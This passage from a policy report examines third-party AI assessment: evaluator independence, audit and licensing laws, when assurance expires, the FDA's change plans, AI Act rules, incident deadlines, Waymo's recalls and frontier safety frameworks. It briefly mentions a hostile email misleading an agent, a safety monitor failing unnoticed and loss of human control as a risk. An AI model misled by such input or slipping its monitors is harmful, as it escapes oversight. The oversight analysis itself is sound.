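The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. In September 2026 it published an open letter, signed by more than 100 people, about evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) demands that frontier developers not own or govern these evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, and for companies to use more than one evaluation organisation and let them explain where they disagree.

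In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large loopholes. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As he reads it, the standard requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't clearly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. His comic example is a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves their AI company and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

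Most of these gaps look easy to close with fuller disclosure and a ban on job offers during an evaluation and for a year or two afterwards. Barring everyone who has ever worked for a frontier developer from evaluations would go too far, because it would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Bak-Coleman's most serious point is that an evaluator may soften a report to keep its access. Evaluators can't solve this by setting a standard for themselves, because the developer controls access.

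The UK government has treated assurance partly as an industry to build. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous government, counted 524 companies in a British market worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projected that the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. Third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main challenges. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. Growth alone won't improve the work. Gujarat's audit market was also busy, but auditors competed strongly on price and mostly sold audits for less than they cost to carry out.

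American states have started to regulate the assessors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California enacted two laws in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia doesn't license auditors yet, but HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state should do so and to recommend a law. Illinois now requires yearly audits of frontier developers. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the California bills and views them favourably. California's register will show buyers who is allowed to audit, but it will be of little help in judging quality until the working groups have decided what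 a good audit is.

Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also in talks in September about an industry organisation to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report relayed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such an organisation could hire better experts than most governments can, and it would not depend on a single developer for all its money. But most American brokers have to join the financial authority, and a government commission oversees it. An AI body that developers could leave after a bad report would have much less power over them.

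Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, proposed instead that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults or to learn trade secrets. Two companies that test each other every year might also become lenient with each other. Their findings would be most useful as leads for a neutral assessor to check.

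### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

The main practical objection is that there aren't enough competent assessors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and these experts can usually earn more working for the developer. Funding for independent assessments is also uncertain, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that the current arrangement is unsustainable. If a law requires thousands of audits before enough people can do them, companies will buy any audit that is accepted, even if it is poor.

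This is a good reason to begin with few systems. The spam filter doesn't need an outside assessor, and only a small number of companies develop frontier models. A levy on those companies could pay assessors salaries that compete with the companies' own, and it would be a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on training models. Where no assessor has the necessary skill, the assessment report should list what nobody examined.

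Developers also worry about leaks, and giving more people access does raise that risk, though the increase need not be large. If 300 employees can already read a developer's internal risk evidence, ten auditors add about 3% to that number. The auditors can work on the company's premises and leave without copies, and assigning them to one developer at a time for a fixed term would limit how much know-how they carry to its rivals.

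The hardest objection to answer is that assessments may give people false comfort. PIP's certificate reassured patients and surgeons about implants that the certifier hadn't tested, and without it some of them might have asked more questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, and says New York's law was probably too narrow to change what employers do.

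Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that for outside assessment to work, assessors also need standards for measurement and a way to tell the relevant people outside the company when a system fails. She said somebody must be clearly responsible for each part of the process, and the company must have a duty to fix what the assessors find.

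New York's law lacked the last of these, so an employer could publish a terrible impact ratio and keep using the tool. The same omission would ruin a compulsory assessment of the triage tool. Suppose an assessor with no ties to the developer finds that the tool ranks a third of women with heart attacks too low. Those women are no safer until someone with authority makes the developer correct the tool or stops hospitals from using it.

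## When does assurance expire?

Once the developer corrects the triage tool, the assessor's report describes a version that hospitals no longer use. The report may still be a good guide to the new version, or the correction may have broken something else. An assessment can also go out of date if the tool stays the same but its users or attackers change.

| What changes | Claim that may no longer hold | Example | How quickly it can happen |
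|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The system fails at the measured rate | The developer retrains the triage tool, which then ranks other patients differently | On a date the developer chooses |
| Instructions and filters | The system refuses what it should | An engineer loosens the chatbot's filter after complaints | Any day, sometimes by accident |
| Connected tools | A misled system can do only limited harm | The retailer lets the chatbot change delivery addresses | On a date the operator chooses |
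| Users | The measured rate applies to these people | A large care home opens near the hospital | Gradually, over months |
| Attackers | The safeguards stop a stated attacker | Amateurs get a model that can find unknown software flaws | Within months, without warning |

A change affects only the claims that depend on what changed. If the retailer lets the chatbot change delivery addresses, it needs to retest the access check, but its test of whether the chatbot states the refund policy correctly is probably still valid. A safety case should therefore record, for each claim, what has to stay the same. Without that record, the developer has to repeat every test after a change or guess which ones to repeat.

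Changes in attackers are the easiest to miss because nothing happens at the developer to prompt a review. A security assessment based on the AI tools of July 2026 was out of date by December, when AISI published its results for OpenAI's newer models, even if the developer hadn't changed any code since July.

### Dates, triggers and alarms

Fixed renewal dates suit things that change slowly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly visits from the auditor, which is reasonable for a company's procedures. But a yearly test of a chatbot that its maker updates every two weeks would cover one version in 26. Claims about attackers also need renewal dates, since no other event would obviously trigger a review, but the interval should be months rather than years.

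Retraining and new tools are better handled by a review that the change triggers, because somebody decides to make the change and can test it first. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models uses both triggers and dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer must update its safety report if further training, new tools or more computing power when the model runs materially changes what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, it must do so before release. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing material has changed.

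Gradual changes in users require continuous monitoring. Suppose the hospital sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, about 96 a week, and doctors check what happened to every patient after 48 hours. At its cautious setting, the triage tool misses 2.6% of urgent patients, or two or three a week. The hospital sets an alarm to go off if there are seven or more misses in a week, which would happen by chance about once in 18 months. If the miss rate rose to 10%, the alarm would go off in about 86% of weeks, so the hospital would almost certainly notice within two weeks. The weekly check takes a lot of doctors' time, but a yearly test could leave the same fault undetected for months.

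The alarm should also downgrade the tool automatically, for example by sending every patient straight to a nurse until someone finds the cause. Managers who have to decide whether seven misses are just bad luck will be tempted to wait for another week's figures. Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's classifier did, so the hospital should sometimes plant known errors to check that the alarm still works.

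### Approving an update before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device's AI software before the developer makes them. The developer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The developer has to set the pass marks in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The plans are optional, according to an FDA slide presentation.

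Suppose the triage tool's developer sells it in the United States and wants it to rank patients over 85 more accurately. With invented numbers, the update could go as follows:

1. In its original application, the developer asks for permission to retrain the tool on new records up to twice a year. The plan excludes new types of input, new groups of patients and use without a nurse.
2. The plan requires a test on 1,000 urgent patients, 300 of them over 85, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower confidence bound on sensitivity must be at least 95% overall and 90% for the over-85s. The tool may flag no more than 25% of non-urgent patients.
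3. The plan identifies two risks. More false alarms could lengthen the queue, and nurses could find the new version's mistakes harder to spot.
4. A year after approval, the developer retrains the tool with 4,000 extra records of patients over 85. The new version flags 975 of the 1,000 urgent patients and 288 of the 300 over-85s, but it also flags 29% of non-urgent patients, so it fails.
5. The developer adjusts the setting and tests the tool on 1,000 different urgent patients. The tool flags 971 of them, with a lower bound of 95.9%, and 284 of the 300 over-85s, with a lower bound of 91.5%. It flags 24% of non-urgent patients, so it passes.
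6. Nurses work a simulated shift that includes mistakes typical of the new version, and they correct enough of them.
7. The developer tells hospitals what has changed, updates the product's label with the new results, and releases the update to two hospitals for a month before the rest get it.

The second test needs different patients because a developer that kept retesting on the same 1,000 could eventually find a version that passed by luck. If the developer had released the failed version, the FDA would have treated the release as a deviation from the plan and could have seized the product or gone to court.

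The limits should also stay fixed from one update to the next. If each version only had to come within half a percentage point of the previous one, sensitivity could fall from 97% to 94% in six updates without any update failing. The FDA has a similar safeguard. When a company seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has a change plan, it must use the version of the older device from before any changes under that plan.

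This approach works for the triage tool because its developer can roughly predict what retraining will do. A frontier developer can't plan for abilities it discovers only after training. A regulator could approve the tests and pass marks in advance, but the developer would still have to look for dangers that nobody had listed.

### Substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The retraining in the example probably wouldn't count if the original assessment covered it, but letting the tool rank children would count.

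The rule also applies to customers. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A hospital that retrained the tool on its own records could therefore become responsible for the tool's compliance.

Providers don't yet know exactly which changes count as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question. *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The provider of an old triage tool might therefore put off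 a useful redesign to keep its exemption.

### Quarterly retests for agents

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, relies on short renewal dates. The AI Underwriting Company, which publishes the standard, reviews it every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). The standard also requires third parties to test for harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's task and other high-risk outputs at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

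Retesting every three months is sensible for new attacks but too infrequent to catch every change in the product. A vendor that updates its agent every two weeks will release about six versions between tests. Zeltser, a security specialist, advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest retest. If the retest was in September and the vendor connected the agent to customers' email in October, nobody has tested whether a hostile email can mislead it. The scheme would be stronger if a new connection like this also triggered a retest.

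### Incident reports as late evidence

An incident can provide evidence that no test produced, and someone has to work out which earlier claim it affects. If the triage tool fails to rank a patient and nobody sends that patient to a nurse, this one case refutes the claim that unranked patients always see a nurse. A single missed heart attack doesn't refute a sensitivity of 95%, but several similar cases among women could reveal a group that the tests missed. A rise in reports is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that staff have become better at noticing mistakes.

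Deadlines for reporting incidents with frontier models differ widely. The source for Illinois's deadlines is a summary by the Illinois Senate Republicans.

| Rules | Usual deadline for the first report | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
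| California's SB 53, as passed in 2025 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU code sets its reporting deadlines by the type of harm, while California and Illinois shorten theirs when people are still in danger. The states' approach seems better for preventing harm, because an authority can do more about harm that hasn't happened yet. The EU code allows ten days for a death but only two for a power cut, which looks odd, though it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

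A report written within 72 hours will often be wrong about the cause. The EU code deals with this by requiring updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report that analyses the cause within 60 days after that. It also requires developers to reconsider their safety reports after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, so one company's disclosure can prompt others to recheck their own claims.

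All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident. Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Anthropic's first search missed its January 2026 incident, so even a one-hour deadline wouldn't have produced a report until the company found the incident months later. A reporting duty needs a monitoring duty alongside it, and the EU code includes one.

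### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet in 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

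The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had continued despite corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles but was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

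Waymo can have a good crash record even though its cars have behaved dangerously. The company says that none of the closed-lane incidents in the recall caused a collision or injury, so they don't appear in crash statistics. A thousand more like them wouldn't change its injury rate, although each would put road workers at risk. Because the cars share software, a fault can repeat quickly, as it did with seven cars on 18 May.

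A software fix is a new safety claim and needs its own evidence. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every affected car (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

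California's response was proportionate because it barred Waymo's cars only from freeways, where the evidence had failed, and still let them use ordinary streets. Potter says in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* likewise reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. An automatic rule could have imposed the restriction sooner. If it had suspended freeway driving after the second closed-lane incident since the June fix, the suspension would have begun by 6 November at the latest, before the three incidents on 9 November.

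### Fixes that can't wait

Developers can fairly object that constant review would delay safety fixes. Releasing a fix before review is safer when good monitoring would catch any new fault quickly. Suppose a fault in the triage tool harms two patients a week across all hospitals, and reviewing the fix would take six weeks. Waiting would harm 12 patients. If the unreviewed fix has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that harms five patients a week, and monitoring would catch this after four weeks, releasing the fix immediately would harm two patients on average, so the developer should release it. But if nobody would notice the new fault for six months, the expected harm rises to 13 patients, and waiting is slightly better.

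An exemption for urgent fixes should favour changes that only restrict a system or return it to a version that has already passed. Waymo did something like this after one of its empty cars encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company made operational changes that day, and the formal recall followed in May. Restrictions can also cause harm. For example, switching off the triage tool gives the nurses more work. But the effects of a restriction are usually easier to predict than those of retraining.

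For any other urgent fix, the developer should have to show that the fault is causing serious harm or is about to. It should also have to change as little as possible, run a short set of essential tests, notify the authority the same day and keep the previous version ready in case the fix makes things worse. The authority should count how often each developer uses the exemption, because one that declares an emergency every month is probably avoiding review.

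The exemption also needs an end date. Under the EU code, a developer acting in good faith can get 15 extra days to deliver its full safety report if it sends an interim one without delay. The developer of an urgent fix to the triage tool could have the same 15 days to supply full test results. If it missed that deadline, hospitals would have to go back to the last approved version, or to nurses alone if that version was the dangerous one.

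## How much of this do present laws and standards require?

A deadline for delivering full test results matters only if a law requires those results, and in early December 2026 few laws do. The EU has the most detailed rules, but its duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The American state laws on frontier models rely heavily on documents that developers write about themselves.

| Regime | Systems covered | Evidence due | Who checks it | What happens on failure |
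|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses except biometrics, from 2 December 2027 | Hiring, credit scoring, education, border control and similar uses | Technical file, risk and quality management, logs, signed declaration | The provider, then possibly a national authority | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; removal from the market |
| AI Act, biometrics, from 2 December 2027 | Remote face recognition, emotion recognition and similar systems | As above | A notified body, unless the provider applies standards that cover the requirements | As above |
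| AI Act, regulated products, from 2 August 2028 | AI that keeps people safe in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products | As above, within the product's own assessment | Whoever the product law names | As above, plus penalties under the product law |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, already in force | The most capable general-purpose models | Model tests, risk assessments, incident reports, adequate security | The developer, the EU's AI Office and, under the code of practice, outside evaluators | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
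| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers of frontier models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | State officials and, in Illinois from 2028, an outside auditor | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| China's rules on generative AI | Services open to the public | Samples of training data and answers, scored against fixed pass marks | The provider or an assessor it hires, then the internet regulator | No registration, or an order to suspend the service |
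| White House accord and Paris Call | Companies that joined | Outside assessment, loosely defined | Left open | No statutory fine |

The limit on EU fines is normally the higher of the two figures. The lower figure applies to smaller firms under the rules for high-risk systems, but not under the rules for general-purpose models.

### What a high-risk provider will have to do

Once the rules apply, the triage tool's provider will have to look for risks and reduce them throughout the tool's life, check its training and test data for gaps and bias, and keep a technical file for ten years. The tool must log its own activity, allow nurses to oversee it, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also have a quality-management system and a plan for monitoring the tool in use. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, and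 keep the logs for at least six months.

That is much of the evidence a safety case needs, but the Act doesn't require the provider to combine it into an argument for the system's safety.

The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment bodies. The triage tool belongs to both groups. Under the amendment it follows the assessment procedure of medical device law, but the amendment gives no separate date for products in both groups. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies because emergency triage is on the list, so a provider that plans for August 2028 is taking a risk.

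Systems already on sale have much longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

The amendment exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

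Smaller firms may submit the technical file on a simplified form. Any provider may also scale its quality-management system to its size, provided it keeps the rigour needed to make the AI system comply. This is sensible because it reduces small firms' paperwork without allowing them to sell more dangerous products, but it will work only if the simplified form does not leave out too much.

### Who needs an outside assessor?

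The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, and in seven of them the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality-management system against the Act, compares the technical file with the requirements, and confirms that the AI system's design and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. A national authority can later demand the file and the data, and sometimes the source code.

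Biometrics is the exception. The provider of a face recognition system needs an outside assessment by a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements, in which case it may assess itself. Self-assessment is reasonable if a standard sets a number that anyone can measure, but harder to defend if the standard mostly prescribes procedures, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to do.

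For regulated products, the law on each product determines whether the manufacturer needs a notified body. Bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI requirements if an authority has checked their independence and competence. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start. The amendment's preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months, so a body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 might be unable to assess the AI requirements.

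The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the job to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. As in the Gujarat experiment, the company doesn't choose its assessor, although it still pays the assessor directly. Few systems will qualify, mainly biometric ones, because most regulated products stay with national authorities.

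### What EN 18286 covers

The CEN-CENELEC standard EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management. A provider that follows it sets up procedures for controlling how it develops, documents and maintains its AI systems. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026, and since that date the law has presumed that providers following the standard comply with Article 17.

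The triage tool's provider could comply fully with EN 18286 and still need separate evidence on accuracy, robustness, security, data and human oversight. The standard also doesn't help a provider avoid a notified body, because that takes standards covering the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 covers Article 17. If the rules applied today, a maker of face recognition could not rely on harmonised standards to assess itself, because none of the necessary ones has been cited.

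The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas. According to European Parliament Research, nine were still in development in October 2026: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were then aiming for the end of 2026.

EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If another standard were ready on 31 December 2026 and took as long, the Commission would cite it in early April 2027. Providers would then have eight months to apply it before the rules for listed uses start, and another eight-month delay would leave them no time. The Commission must also request documents that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws, and the drafters are supposed to base these on standards that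 mostly don't exist yet.

### Speed or consensus?

European standards normally take a long time because many people have to agree on them. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the process, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked the AI committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Working groups would then give final comments on each draft before it went to a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the boards would skip the usual formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

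Suppose a patients' group points out during the enquiry that a draft standard on accuracy doesn't require separate results for people over 85. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, it can still be published without that requirement. Once the Commission cites the standard, a provider that never tested its tool separately on people over 85 may be presumed to comply. The group can expect a response to its comment in the second edition, by which time hospitals may have been using the tool for years.

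CEN-CENELEC replies that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that the measures are exceptional and temporary. Trade unions can take part in this work, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) confirms that people outside the national standards bodies can comment. It also reports a new calendar that strictly limits the time for resolving comments. Short deadlines are harder for a patients' group with one volunteer than for a large technology company that can assign more staff.

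Outsiders also have trouble finding out who is drafting the AI standards. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for documents about them. The complainant wanted openness rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards, but the Ombudsman pointed out that it took no position on disclosing agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

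The committee has reason to move quickly, since missing standards have already helped to delay protection for people by more than a year. But this doesn't justify secrecy, because publishing minutes and a list of participants would take very little time and would show whether the small drafting group leans towards one kind of company. Putting off every objection to the next edition is harder to justify, since the committee could at least sort the comments and resolve those that concern danger to people before publication.

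### The EU's code for frontier models

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models adequately. The AI Office gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for these models.

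For now, the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only this chapter. A developer that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and has to show in some other way that it meets them.

A signatory to the code must consider at least four dangers for each model: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It writes a framework with its criteria for acceptable risk, then sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model meets them. Each signatory chooses its own criteria, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both follow the code.

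Under the code's proportionality principle, the depth of an assessment and the detail of the reports should match the systemic risk. A developer also needn't repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. For example, a developer that adjusts a tested model to give shorter answers could reuse most of the old results. But if the developer connected the model to tools for controlling other computers, the old results on cyberattacks would no longer be enough.

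The code also requires developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

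The second exception is practical because very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a strict rule might block every release. But a developer could exploit it by offering two days' access on poor terms and then reporting that no suitable evaluator had applied. The AI Office should ask to see the offer as well as the result. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. That is more access than many evaluators have had. However, it covers only models, and this part of the code does not give evaluators the broad access to the company that an auditor would have at AAL-2.

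The code requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this measure as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and gives a checklist for it. The report came out in October 2026, 15 months after the code, and until then signatories had to interpret the measure themselves.

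The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve it through a formal legal act, on the ground that codes of practice have only limited legal effect.

### Three state laws and one yearly audit

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased model weights, handles internal use and draws on recognised standards. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state summaries of its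 assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, and the summary must state how far they were involved. Neither duty sets a minimum, so a company that involved hardly anyone could apparently comply by saying so. The law also does not cover many strong models because they fall below its computing threshold, as did most of the Claude models released in 2026.

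New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in design. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual outside audit of frontier developers, which neither California nor New York does. How useful the audit is depends on the criteria the auditor applies. As of September 2026, no standard defined a rigorous AI audit, and the laws in this field are built around frameworks that developers write. An Illinois auditor will therefore probably have to assess a developer mainly against the developer's own framework.

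Suppose two developers each train ten models. The first promises to test every model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks before its staff use it, and misses two. The second promises to test "where appropriate" and tests three. An auditor checking each company against its own promises would report two breaches at the first and none at the second. If an external standard required testing every model, the auditor would report two failures at the first and seven at the second.

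An audit against a company's own framework can still catch carelessness, such as a safeguard that has been off for months, and it makes publishing promises the company doesn't intend to keep riskier. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Illinois has about a year to reduce this problem before the first audits. It could have auditors also report what the framework leaves out and which of its promises are too vague to check. California's planned working groups on standards for independent verifiers might provide a common standard, if they finish in time.

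### The White House's order and accord

Federal policy in 2026 has come largely from the White House, through an executive order in June and an accord with AI companies in September. Neither has the standing of a law passed by Congress. The order directs federal agencies and a later president can cancel it, while the accord lasts only as long as both sides want to keep it.

The accord calls for independent assessors but, as Desai complained, doesn't define independence. A consultancy that earns $300,000 from the assessment and $10 million a year from the same client for other work could claim to be independent. So could a non-profit whose main donor owns shares in the developer, or a rival AI company. Some of the accord's deadlines fall in December 2026, so companies may have to settle on their own definitions before anyone agrees on a common one.

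### How good are the developers' frameworks?

California's law and the EU's code both rely on safety frameworks that developers write, so the quality of those frameworks matters a good deal. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in other safety-critical industries and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

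The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. The researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. The companies could therefore improve a lot by learning from each other, but nearly half of what the researchers looked for was missing from all the frameworks.

Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, named a level of capability at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The lack of a numerical limit is partly excusable, since nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to compare it with one. The failure to name a capability level for pausing is much harder to excuse, because a company can test for a capability and decide in advance what to do if it finds it.

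The study scored documents, so it would underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that ignores its own framework. Several companies have revised their frameworks since. The criteria also reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and a critic who thinks methods from other industries suit AI badly would choose different criteria. Even so, if a law mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, a framework that scores 35% gives the regulator little to enforce.

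### China's pass marks and the Paris Call

China has put numerical requirements in a standard, which European drafters have mostly avoided. TC260-003, a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee that later became the basis of a national standard, requires providers of public generative AI services to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Providers must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should.

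The main strength of this approach is that two testers with the same questions could reach much the same result. But the provider may write the questions and run the assessment itself, and a model can still pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. Many of the banned answers are political, including anything that undermines the state's "core socialist values". The pass marks therefore measure compliance with censorship as well as safety, and provide little evidence about whether an agent would stay within its task or whether a thief could steal the weights.

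The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 sets no numerical requirements. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

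### What no outsider has to check

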